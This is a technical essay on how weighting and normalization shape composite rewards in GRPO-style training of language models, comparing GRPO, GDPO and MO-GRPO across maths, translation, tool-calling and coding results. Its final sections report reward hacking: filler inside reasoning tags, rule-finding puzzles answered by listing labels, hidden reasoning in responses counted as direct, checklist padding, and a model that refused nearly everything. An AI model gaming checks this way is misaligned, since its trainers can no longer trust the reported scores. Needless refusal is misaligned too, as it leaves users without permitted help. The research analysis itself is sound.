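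Liu and colleagues tested this directly by training three models for 500 steps on a set of 40,000 competition-level maths problems. A response earned 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens, and both components had weight 1. They sampled 16 rollouts of up to 8,000 tokens for each problem. They compared standard GRPO with their own method, GDPO, which normalizes the components separately within each group before adding them.

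For the smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the length score reached its maximum within roughly 100 steps under both methods, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered under GDPO and kept rising to the end, but under GRPO it recovered less and began to decline again after about 400 steps. The two-logit model can explain a delay but not the early fall, which points to interference of the kind Schaul and colleagues describe. Cutting responses short may also have cut out reasoning that the model needed.

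After training, the models took the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, with room for 32,000 tokens per response:

| Model | Accuracy before | After GRPO | After GDPO | Over 4,000 tokens before | After GRPO | After GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
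| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

All six trained models scored below their starting model. The smallest gap, 0.4 points for the 1.5B model under GDPO, is too small to mean anything on a test with 30 problems. The other five gaps range from 2.3 to 9.1 points.

On two other benchmarks, Minerva and Olympiad Bench, accuracy instead rose for every model under both methods. The starting models exceeded 4,000 tokens most often on AIME, so a length limit should hurt most there.

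On AIME, GRPO raised the 1.5B model's total reward while lowering its accuracy. Before training, its responses would have averaged 0.298 for correctness and 0.085 for length, a total of 0.38. After training, the total was 1.12. Even a perfect optimizer might have given up some accuracy at these weights, so the final scores don't show that the order of learning did lasting damage. The fall and recovery during training are better evidence about the order.

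Lu and colleagues found a similar order with three pass-or-fail components: accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They trained Qwen3-8B with a method that keeps adjusting the components' weights, favouring those with large gradients or gradients that also help the others. Each weight started at one third. The weight on conciseness quickly settled near 0.2, while the weight on accuracy kept growing. The weights partly reflect the adjustment rule, but separate training curves also showed conciseness improving quickly.

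### What makes a component easy

We can call a component easy for a given starting policy if training on it alone brings it close to its maximum in few steps. At least three properties affect this, and one can make a component easier while another makes it harder.

How quickly a component improves depends partly on its starting pass rate p, which sets the reward's variance, p(1 − p). This rate depends on the policy as well as the component. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound that grows as the reward's variance under the starting policy shrinks. It also proves, for a simplified policy with a separate logit for each output, that the same reward can have useful variance under one starting model and almost none under another. The paper's experiments, with models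 of up to 8 billion parameters, support the link between variance and speed.

Another factor is how readily small parameter changes produce the behaviour. Schaul and colleagues write the gradient of a component as f(J) × v, where f depends only on the component's current score, J, and v captures how the parameters affect that score. In the two-logit model, v is the same size for both components. The AIME figures suggest that this was wrong for length and correctness. The 1.5B model started with 8.5% of its AIME responses within the limit and 29.8% correct, so p(1 − p) is 0.08 for length and 0.21 for correctness. On starting rates alone, correctness should have improved faster. The comparison is rough, since training used other problems and a tighter token cap, and on the easier MATH benchmark the same calculation favours length. Still, length probably has a much larger v, because stopping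 sooner is a single change that works on every prompt, whereas learning to solve a geometry problem may do little for one in number theory.

In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) found large differences of this sort between tasks. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three sets of maths problems, basic arithmetic had squared gradients up to 33 times as large as the others, even after its reward had almost stopped improving. Larger advantages went with larger gradients within a task, much as the simple theory predicts, but this relationship disappeared between tasks, and neither reward nor response length explained the differences. Sampling tasks in proportion to their gradients lowered the 7B model's average accuracy on the maths tasks from 69.7% to 66.0%. These were separate tasks with their own prompts rather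 than components of one reward, but the result is a good reason not to predict the order in which components saturate from pass rates alone.

The remaining property is the density of feedback, or how often scores differ within a group. A pass-or-fail test gives the same 0 to a near miss and to nonsense, while a graded score can distinguish them and so guide the policy before its first full success. This is why Mistral had less data to discard when it rewarded the fraction of tests passed.

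### When the order reverses or disappears

Components can help each other. In the equation for J₁, the interference term is negative because changes to the shared parameter that improve one component worsen the other. If the same changes improved both, the term would be positive and the faster component would speed up the slower one. Lu and colleagues found that accuracy and clarity pushed Qwen3-8B in much the same direction, while conciseness was roughly independent of both. With Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, however, shorter responses consistently came with lower accuracy.

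A stronger starting policy shortens the delay, as the table of starting rates shows. It can also reverse the order of the pushes, because p(1 − p) is as small near 1 as near 0. If the policy already gets the format right 99% of the time, it has little left to learn about format, and the push for format is 0.01, half the push for correctness at a 2% success rate.

A short supervised phase is one way to get a better start. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, Razin and colleagues reached an average training reward of 0.10 with reinforcement learning alone and 0.54 with supervised training first. Higher learning rates and more random sampling did not help. A supervised phase with only 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual steps achieved 96% of the full phase's reward. The models were small and are now old, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their age.

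A policy can learn the harder component first if that component gives partial credit. In the tool-calling task of Liu and colleagues, the correctness score gives credit for each matching tool name, parameter name and value, while the format score is all or nothing. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model used the right format in only 4.7% of its benchmark responses. When the researchers trained it with GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, correctness rose about as much as with GDPO, but format never improved and averaged 0% on the benchmark over five runs. Partial credit is only part of the explanation, because correctness also had a wider range and therefore a larger effective weight.

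Partial credit can also draw the policy toward a half-right answer instead of the right one. Shang and colleagues show that in a simplified policy whose outputs share no features, the logit of each output grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Suppose a half-right answer earns 0.5 and has probability 0.3, a fully right answer earns 1 and has probability 0.01, and everything else earns 0. The average reward is 0.16, so the half-right answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.3 × 0.34, or 0.10, and the right answer's at 0.01 × 0.84, or 0.008. The half-right answer's logit grows about 12 times as fast, and Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stall near such an answer for an arbitrarily long time.

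## How does normalization change the chosen weights?

The pushes calculated so far leave out the last step of GRPO, the division by a standard deviation. Standard GRPO adds the weighted components, then divides the total by its standard deviation. MO-GRPO and GDPO, two methods built for composite rewards, divide each component by its own standard deviation before adding them. Dividing the components separately erases the scales on which the developer scored them, which the developer may have chosen on purpose.

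### How closely a component tracks the advantage

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived a formula for what happens when the code adds first. Let R_i be one component with its weight already multiplied in, σ_i its standard deviation within a group, and σ the standard deviation of the total, R. In a very large group, the advantage is A = (R − mean of R)/σ, and its covariance with the component is

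$$\mathrm{Cov}(R_i, A) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R_i,\; R_1 + \cdots + R_n)}{\sigma} = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma}$$

where X_i is the sum of the component's covariances with all the others. The advantage has a standard deviation of 1, so dividing by σ_i gives the correlation:

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma_i\,\sigma}$$

For uncorrelated components X_i is zero, and the correlation is simply σ_i/σ.

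Suppose that within a group, correctness has a standard deviation of 0.3 and length has a standard deviation of 0.9, both have weight 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Their variances add up to 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90, so the standard deviation of the summed reward, σ, is 0.95. The correlation with the advantage is then 0.32 for correctness and 0.95 for length. Squaring these correlations gives each component's share of the variance in the advantage, 10% for correctness and 90% for length. A component's effective weight, its actual influence on the update, therefore depends on how widely its scores vary as well as on its weight in the code.

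MO-GRPO divides each component by its own standard deviation before adding. Ichihara and colleagues show that the correlation then becomes

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{1 + Z_i}{\sqrt{n + Y}}$$

where Z_i is the sum of the component's correlations with the others, and Y is the sum of Z_i over all n components. Without correlations, every component gets 1/√n, whatever its spread. The table shows both calculations for the same two components, with different correlations between them.

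| Correlation between correctness and length scores | Correctness, adding first | Length, adding first | Either one, normalizing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | −0.19 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The length component raises the average advantage of correct responses if they tend to be short and lowers it if they tend to be long. In the last row, the reduction is large enough that rollouts that are more correct get lower advantages on average, so training makes them less likely. With these spreads, this happens whenever the correlation between the components is below −1/3.

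Standard GRPO preserves the relative weights, despite the 0.32. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) points out that all the rollouts in a group share one denominator, so the division scales the group's whole update without changing the relative weights. One point of correctness still counts as much as one point of length. Correctness has little influence in this group because the rollouts' correctness scores are nearly the same.

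Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion from the expected update in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*. If the standard deviations are treated as constants, adding the rewards before normalizing follows the developer's weights, w, while normalizing each reward first follows w/σ, with a different σ for every prompt. Only normalizing first changes the exchange rates between rewards, and in the example it makes one point of correctness worth three points of length.

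### A translator that stopped translating

Ichihara and colleagues began with a bandit, a problem in which the policy repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Each of the 50 options had a hidden value, and three reward functions returned that value plus random noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. They also subtracted a tenth of the noisiest reward from the middle one to make them conflict. With a group size of eight and five random seeds, GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, did no better, while MO-GRPO learned all three rewards.

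This is weaker evidence about trade-offs than it seems, because all three rewards favour the same option on average. Normalizing helped by reducing the noise relative to the real differences between options. Those differences are about a third the size of the noise in the plain sum and more than twice its size after normalizing. If the component with the smallest spread had been the noisy one, normalizing would have amplified the noise.

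In the translation experiments, models of about 3 billion parameters were trained to translate English into Japanese, with a reward that summed two conflicting scores. BLEURT is a learned measure of how well a translation matches a reference, and jReadability measures how easy Japanese text is to read. On the test texts, the untrained models' readability scores varied roughly two to four times as much as their BLEURT scores. As a check outside the training reward, GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with the untrained model's.

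| Model | Training | BLEURT | Readability | Sum | Wins against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | 50% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 50% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 1.48 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 1.45 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1.33 | 50% |
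| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1.39 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 88.8% |

Under GRPO, the Llama model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example, it turned an English sentence about technology and working from home into a simpler English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for BLEURT. The MO-GRPO model's Japanese version scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for BLEURT. The English sentence had the higher total, 1.56 to 1.09.

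GRPO optimized the summed reward and reached a higher total than MO-GRPO in all three models, but the judge preferred MO-GRPO's translations in each case. MO-GRPO optimized a different objective, which gave BLEURT more weight, and the judge's preferences happened to match it. This doesn't easily explain the Qwen result, where the win rate reached 88.8% even though both training scores barely changed.

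Two further experiments suggest that normalizing within each group was not essential. When Llama translated into Chinese with another readability score, 68.7% of its outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty for non-Chinese text to the readability score, and the share of non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO. GRPO's win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%, so most of the difference had come from a readability score that rewarded the wrong language.

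In the other experiment, they measured each score's mean and standard deviation once, on older texts, and used those fixed values throughout training. This also prevented the failure, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. Dividing a score by a fixed number has the same effect as changing its weight, so a well-chosen pair of weights might have been enough. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing by group, but add that fixed values have to be measured before training and may work poorly for some kinds of text.

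The conflict also depends on the model. GRPO raised the readability of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's output from 0.66 to 0.69 and left BLEURT at 0.68. When the components do conflict, giving them equal influence can leave both scores almost unchanged. On general instructions, Ichihara and colleagues combined a quality score that favours long answers with a score for matching the reference answer's length. With MO-GRPO, the smaller Qwen model's quality score went from 5.55 to 5.51 and its length score from 0.42 to 0.44. GRPO raised the quality score to 5.81 but lowered the length score to 0.36. Ichihara and colleagues consider MO-GRPO's result correct here because both scores matter, but a developer who cared mainly about quality would have gained nothing from the training. MO-GRPO, as published, has no weights that would let the developer favour quality.

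### GDPO and the tool-calling runs

Liu and colleagues justify GDPO differently, arguing that adding the components before normalizing loses information. In their example, two rollouts are scored on two pass-or-fail checks, and one rollout fails both. If the other passes one check, the totals are 0 and 1. If it passes both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases, because with only two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation (computed here with G − 1) cancels the size of the gap. Normalizing the components separately gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. Liu and colleagues argue that a response passing both checks deserves the stronger signal.

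GDPO normalizes each component within its group, multiplies the results by the weights and adds them:

$$A_i = w_1\,\frac{r_{1,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_1)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1)} + \cdots + w_n\,\frac{r_{n,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_n)}$$

It then normalizes these sums across the batch of prompts. The sums in each group already average zero, so this second step only divides every sum by the same number. This keeps updates from growing as developers add components, and doesn't change the components' relative weights. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

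MO-GRPO used the per-component step in 2025. GDPO, which Liu and colleagues published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adds the weights and the batch step. The GDPO paper does not cite MO-GRPO.

GDPO distinguishes more combinations of scores than GRPO in general, but it can still lose information when it adds the normalized components. In the earlier four-rollout example, the correct answer without tags and the wrong answer with tags both get zero advantage under GDPO too, because both components have the same spread. Liu and colleagues also describe three rollouts that score 1, 1, 0 on one component and 0, 0, 1 on the other. All three totals are 1, so GRPO learns nothing from the group. GDPO with equal weights doesn't either, because the normalized scores are +0.58, +0.58, −1.15 and −0.58, −0.58, +1.15, which cancel exactly, although the paper presents this group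 as a case where GDPO gives nonzero advantages.

The main evidence for GDPO from repeated runs comes from tool calling. Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per prompt, and repeated every configuration five times. They then tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark for using software tools.

| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
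|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO scored higher on both measures with both models, by 1.7 to 2.6 points in accuracy. The benchmark results are averages over five runs, which is more than most papers in this area report, but the paper doesn't give their spread, so it's hard to say how much of a two-point gap is chance. GDPO's runs varied more than GRPO's in how long they took to learn the format.

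In coding runs with three reward components, GDPO's pass rates were within a percentage point of GRPO's on all four benchmarks. Fewer of GDPO's responses exceeded the length limit or contained bugs.

### Why dropping the division can cost a component

Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2 don't divide advantages by the standard deviation, because doing so gives extra influence to very easy and very hard questions, where rewards barely vary. Within a group, leaving out the division doesn't change how strongly each component of a composite reward correlates with the advantage, since every advantage would be divided by the same number. But in the tool-calling runs, leaving it out reduced correct formatting from 76.3% to 0%.

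The wider range of the correctness score, −3 to 3 against 0 or 1 for format, may explain the failure. If all the rollouts in a group are equally correct and half have the right format, their advantages without division are ±0.5. If they all share the same format and half score 3 for correctness and half −3, their advantages are ±3, six times as large. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages ±1 in both groups, so what the policy learns about format from the first kind of group is not outweighed by the second. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability, and no experiment separates that from the difference in scale.

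In translation, the omission had mixed effects. Llama's Japanese was less distorted than under GRPO, with readability at 0.77 instead of 0.90. When translating into Chinese, Llama wrote in another language 70.7% of the time, slightly more often than under GRPO.

### The last few failures

Dividing a component by its own standard deviation has its strongest effect when almost every rollout passes. If a share p of the group passes, the advantages on that component are

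$$\text{pass: } +\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \qquad\qquad \text{fail: } -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

In a group of 16 where one rollout fails the format check, that rollout gets −3.87 for format and each of the others gets +0.26. An evenly split component gives ±1. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) derives −3.75 for the failure because it divides by G − 1 in the standard deviation.

Suppose half of the 16 answers are correct, and the one badly formatted response is among them. At equal weights, the advantages before any batch step are:

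| Response | Number in group | Adding first | Normalizing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, good format | 7 | +1.13 | +1.26 |
| Wrong, good format | 8 | −0.88 | −0.74 |
| Correct, bad format | 1 | −0.88 | −2.87 |

Adding the rewards before normalizing treats the badly formatted correct answer and the wrong answers alike. Normalizing each reward first pushes the correct answer down almost four times as hard as the wrong ones. With a format weight of 0.1 instead of 1, the correct answer would get +0.61, so an appropriate weight can prevent this reversal. The method in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) rules out the reversal by combining the normalized scores so that no secondary component can lift a response the primary component disfavours above a response it favours.

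The extra pressure is sometimes useful. If software rejects one response in 16 because it can't find the answer, a developer may well want training to concentrate on that failure. But the effective weight rises as the component approaches saturation, even though the developer's chosen weight stays the same. When half the responses pass, the component's standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the weight. When 15 out of 16 pass, the standard deviation is 0.24, and dividing by it roughly quadruples the weight.

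The batch step can add to this. Wang and colleagues show that with a single component, it multiplies the advantages by √(B/M), where B is the number of groups in the batch and M is the number whose rewards vary within the group. If only a quarter of the groups still vary, their advantages double. Their method, which includes GDPO as a special case, lowers the weight of saturated components.

### A narrower gap between easy and hard

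The same mathematics helps components that almost every rollout fails. In the two-logit model, the push on a component was p(1 − p). Dividing by the component's standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), changes the push to √(p(1 − p)). For format at 50%, the push rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and for correctness at 2%, it rises from 0.02 to 0.14. The push on format therefore falls from almost 13 times the push on correctness to 3.6 times.

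The pass rate now rises at the speed w(p(1 − p))^(3/2), and the time from p₀ to p₁ is

$$T = \frac{2}{w}\left[\frac{2p-1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right]_{p_0}^{p_1}$$

Format, starting at 50%, takes 5.3 units of time to reach 90%. Correctness takes the following multiples of format's time:

| Starting rate of correctness | Push p(1 − p) | Push √(p(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 times | 2 times |
| 2% | 5.3 times | 3.6 times |
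| 1% | 9.1 times | 4.7 times |
| 0.1% | 77 times | 13 times |

Normalizing helps most where correctness starts lowest, but format still finishes first.

These figures assume very large groups. With groups of 16 rollouts, when 2% of answers are correct, most groups contain no correct answer to reinforce. The average push on correctness is then 0.07 instead of 0.14, and the push on format is about 7 times as large.

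### Lost scales, amplified noise and double counting

Some reward scales reflect how much each part matters. The word-problem reward of Chawla and colleagues gives 4.0 for a correct answer and 1.0 for complete answer tags, presumably because correctness matters more. GDPO with equal weights would give the two equal importance. A developer can restore the ratio through the weights, but each weight now applies to a standard deviation instead of a point, and the size of a standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose the length scores in one group run from 0.2 to 0.9, and those in another from 0.88 to 0.90. After normalization, the trivial differences in the second group count as much as the large ones in the first.

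Small differences between a judge's scores may be mostly noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the random error in GRPO's update for a prompt. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, so halving the standard deviation quadruples it. The proof concerns a single reward, but the same reasoning applies to each component that the code normalizes separately. When the code adds the components before normalizing, differences in the other components keep the standard deviation of the sum, which it divides by, from becoming so small.

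This problem mostly doesn't affect pass-or-fail checks in small groups. Olaleye and colleagues note that with four rollouts, a check that varies at all has a standard deviation of either 0.50 or 0.58, so dividing by it hardly changes the weights. They conclude that the reweighting matters mainly for continuous scores. Correctness in the tool-calling task is nearly continuous. With 16 rollouts, the reweighting can also matter for pass-or-fail components, whose standard deviation can be as small as 0.24, as in the format example.

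Even after normalization, a property shared by several components counts more than once. Suppose two of three equally weighted components always match and the third is independent. By the formula of Ichihara and colleagues, each matching component has a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage, and the independent one has a correlation of 0.45.

Olaleye and colleagues measured this overlap in tool-calling runs where format, length and structure added reward only if accuracy was positive, so the components tended to rise and fall together. If the components had been normalized over the whole batch and then added, the overlap would have accounted for 34% of the variance in the total with two components and 57% with four. To remove the overlap, they tried decorrelating the normalized scores before adding them. With three components, this gave 3.8% higher training reward than GDPO but slightly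 lower accuracy on held-out examples.

Their correction can also go too far. In a maths run with two almost identical components weighted 1.0 and 0.3, the lower-weighted one received a negative weight, and the format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

### Replications and failures

The largest reported benefit of separate normalization outside the original papers comes from image captioning. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter vision model at Apple on three continuous scores that measured how many of a caption's claims were right, how much of a reference caption it covered, and how well it read. With separate normalization, the model scored 52.0 on DCScore, a measure of correctness and completeness. Adding the scores before normalizing gave 38.0, below the untrained model's 43.3, and average caption length fell from 131 to 96. This fits the prediction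 that normalizing first matters most for continuous scores, but it is only one comparison on one model.

Hu and colleagues compared the methods on programming problems, with seven reward components ranging from valid syntax to passing every test. They trained four sizes of Qwen's coding model and averaged the share of problems solved across four benchmarks.

| Model size | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
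|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.84% | 25.96% | 25.95% |
| 1.5B | 32.48% | 35.59% | 35.40% |
| 3B | 41.93% | 43.29% | 43.41% |
| 7B | 47.64% | 47.28% | 48.88% |

GDPO made no real difference at the three smaller model sizes and gained 1.6 points over the baseline at the largest. The paper's own method, CorrGRPO, beat both at every size, reaching 51.49% with the 7B model. It keeps the plain weighted sum and changes only the group's shared denominator, which shrinks when the components disagree. On these problems, adjusting how strongly each group counted helped more than changing the relative weights of the components.

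Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, report that GDPO improved accuracy on questions about images by 2 percentage points on average. In the full version of their method with a 7-billion-parameter model, GDPO led GRPO by only 0.1 points on each of two benchmarks, but in a version with less varied preparatory training it led by 6 points on one of them. GRPO's rewards also fell sharply near the end of most runs. Chen and colleagues used one random seed and didn't test separate normalization apart from the rest of GDPO.

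Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, trained models that generate several tokens at once, normalizing their accuracy and speed scores separately. When they removed separate normalization, training on grade-school maths became noisier and slower and peaked at a lower reward.

The clearest report of failure is a chapter by Verma (2026) in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*. Verma trained a search agent on five reward components: overlap with the reference answer, grounding, cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. Adding them had worked with a gate that made the other rewards depend on correctness. Verma then tried normalizing each component separately, in a variant called Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization. This variant shares its initials and per-component normalization with NVIDIA's GDPO, but Verma says it is a different method.

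None of the four versions beat the earlier agent. The plain five-component version failed, with no benchmark score recorded. Another crashed, a gated version ran out of memory at about step 213, and the last had learned nothing by about step 250. Verma calls this a clean negative result, which is too strong because two versions have no measurements and a third stopped for lack of memory. The successful agent also used a separate technique to keep its outputs varied, so normalization was not the only difference in the comparison.

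Verma blames correlation between the components, saying that their separate updates partly cancelled and diluted the correctness signal. Negative correlation would cause cancellation, and Verma's description allows for it, because better searches also tended to cost more. Positive correlation would instead strengthen the components' joint influence, according to the formula of Ichihara and colleagues. The correctness signal can be diluted even if the components are uncorrelated. With five independent components at equal weights, each one's correlation with the advantage is 1/√5, or 0.45. If the gate had let correctness dominate the sum, equal normalized weights would have cut correctness's share of the variation to a fifth.

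## What does exploitation of a component look like?

Weights and normalization determine how hard training pushes on a component, but not how the policy raises that component's score. A format score goes up just as much when the model puts filler between its tags as when it learns to reason there. In their survey, Wang and colleagues use "reward hacking" for any case where training raises the reward while making the intended result worse. That definition covers both misweighting and exploitation. Telling them apart requires checking whether the policy delivered the property the component stands for.

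### Format: tags without reasoning

*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The model earned 1 point for putting its reasoning and answer in the usual tags correctly, and lost 1 for incorrect formatting. It earned 2 points for a right answer, lost 1.5 for a wrong one, and lost 2 if the scoring program couldn't find its answer. Correcting the format therefore raised the reward by 2 points, while correcting a wrong answer raised it by 3.5.

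Under early versions of Xie and colleagues' format rule, the model kept finding shortcuts, such as skipping the reasoning section, reasoning inside the answer section, guessing several times, or filling the reasoning section by repeating the question or writing a phrase like "thinking process here". The filler is plainly exploitation, because the tags were supposed to contain reasoning and didn't. Xie and colleagues then required each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order, and the reasoning to be genuine, which is much harder for a program to check than the number of tags. They describe the final reward as nearly unhackable, and the model's average accuracy on the puzzles rose from 19% to 89%. They don't report how often each shortcut occurred, so the list shows what a policy can find but not how much each shortcut matters.

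Not every format reward leads to filler. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) audited a 3-billion-parameter model whose format reward had a threshold of three lines of reasoning. On 1,319 grade-school maths problems the model wrote six lines on average, so it wasn't just doing the minimum. Rescoring the answers with a more forgiving parser raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points for five of the reward combinations, but by 9 points for a combination of three rewards. The model trained on that combination often solved the problem but put the answer in the wrong place, which is a failure to learn the format rather than exploitation of it.

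Correctness checks can also accept answers that don't solve the task. In the puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, a model has to find a general rule, such as "trains with red cars go east". Models trained against an automatic checker stopped looking for rules and instead listed the right label for each train. The checker accepted these lists because it only tested whether the output fitted the examples.

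A newer case combines format and length. Some models can either reason at length or answer directly, and to save tokens, developers reward a correct direct answer more than a correct reasoned one. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined one such model, AutoThink, after the first stage of its training. AutoThink's training code treated a response as direct if it began with the marker that closes the reasoning section. On the 2024 AIME, these "direct" responses averaged 10,845 tokens, and the openly reasoned ones averaged 11,976. In one example, the model wrote the closing marker, reasoned at length with words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", and then wrote the marker again. The policy was exploiting the reward by reasoning in responses that counted as direct. The extent of this varied between benchmarks, and on Minerva the direct responses were less than half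 as long as the reasoned ones.

Gan and colleagues penalized any direct response longer than twice the average length of the final solutions in the openly reasoned responses to the same problem. Direct responses on AIME then averaged 995 tokens and made up 1.7% of responses, compared with 22.8% for AutoThink's first stage. Most of the hidden reasoning seems to have moved back into the section meant for it.

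### Length: too short or too long

AdaptThink is another method for training such models. Its setting δ controls how strongly the reward favours direct answers. Gan and colleagues tested the published models for three values of δ on five maths benchmarks. All of these models were trained from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model.

| Model | Average accuracy | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
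| Starting model | 37.0% | 12,736 |
| AdaptThink, δ = 0 | 39.6% | 7,356 |
| AdaptThink, δ = 0.02 | 38.1% | 5,849 |
| AdaptThink, δ = 0.05 | 36.1% | 5,104 |

With δ at 0, AdaptThink shortened responses by 42% and raised accuracy. Raising δ to 0.05 saved another 31% of the tokens but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Because the responses did get shorter, the loss mostly reflects the trade-off set by δ rather than exploitation. A company paying for millions of responses might accept that loss, and anyone else could choose a lower δ. The same explanation fits the AIME runs of Liu and colleagues, where the models obeyed the length limit and lost up to 9 points. AdaptThink does show some exploitation, since its direct responses contain words typical of hidden reasoning more often than those of Gan and colleagues' own model.

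Policies can also pad their answers when a judge gives credit for extra material, even if no component mentions length. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to give medical advice, using a reward that adds up points from a checklist. The model's answers became four times as long. To the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in text.

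A version trained with half the response limit gave answers that were 42% shorter but hardly any better by the physicians' criteria. It scored 27.1, compared with 26.0 for the version with the full limit and 54.1 for the untrained model. The extra length was mainly a way to collect checklist points, so a length penalty would have shortened the answers without fixing the underlying problem.

### Safety: refusing too much

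A refusal earns a full safety score on almost any prompt, and the model can refuse without working out whether the request is harmful. In one experiment, *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) trained four models using only a safety classifier's feedback. The smallest learned to refuse nearly everything, and its helpfulness score on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. The other three became slightly more helpful on those prompts, by about 0.05. The paper suggests that the smallest model lacked the capacity to optimize the reward in a better way.

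A policy that refuses every request shows misweighting rather than exploitation, at least if safety means avoiding harmful output. The refusals are safe, and a reward without a helpfulness component gives helpfulness a weight of zero.

Adding a penalty for refusing harmless requests raises the question of how large it should be. Suppose that, as far as the policy can tell, a request is harmful with probability q. Refusing gains the safety weight w_s if the request is harmful and costs the over-refusal weight w_o if it isn't. Ignoring other components, refusing pays when

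$$q\,w_s > (1-q)\,w_o, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q > \frac{w_o}{w_s + w_o}$$

At equal weights, the policy should refuse anything that is more likely to be harmful than harmless. If safety has ten times the weight, it should refuse anything with more than a 9% chance of being harmful.

*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a reward with both of these components, plus helpfulness and efficiency, for a model that handles images and text. In early experiments with roughly equal weights for safety and over-refusal, the model swung between refusing harmless requests and complying with unsafe ones, though the researchers give no error rates for these runs. The formula suggests this could happen if the policy was unsure about many requests, because a small shift in its estimates would then move many of them across the threshold. The researchers made the safety weight much larger. The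 efficiency component caused a separate problem. The version borrowed from earlier work rewarded shorter dialogues, which discouraged the model from asking a clarifying question when a request looked risky.

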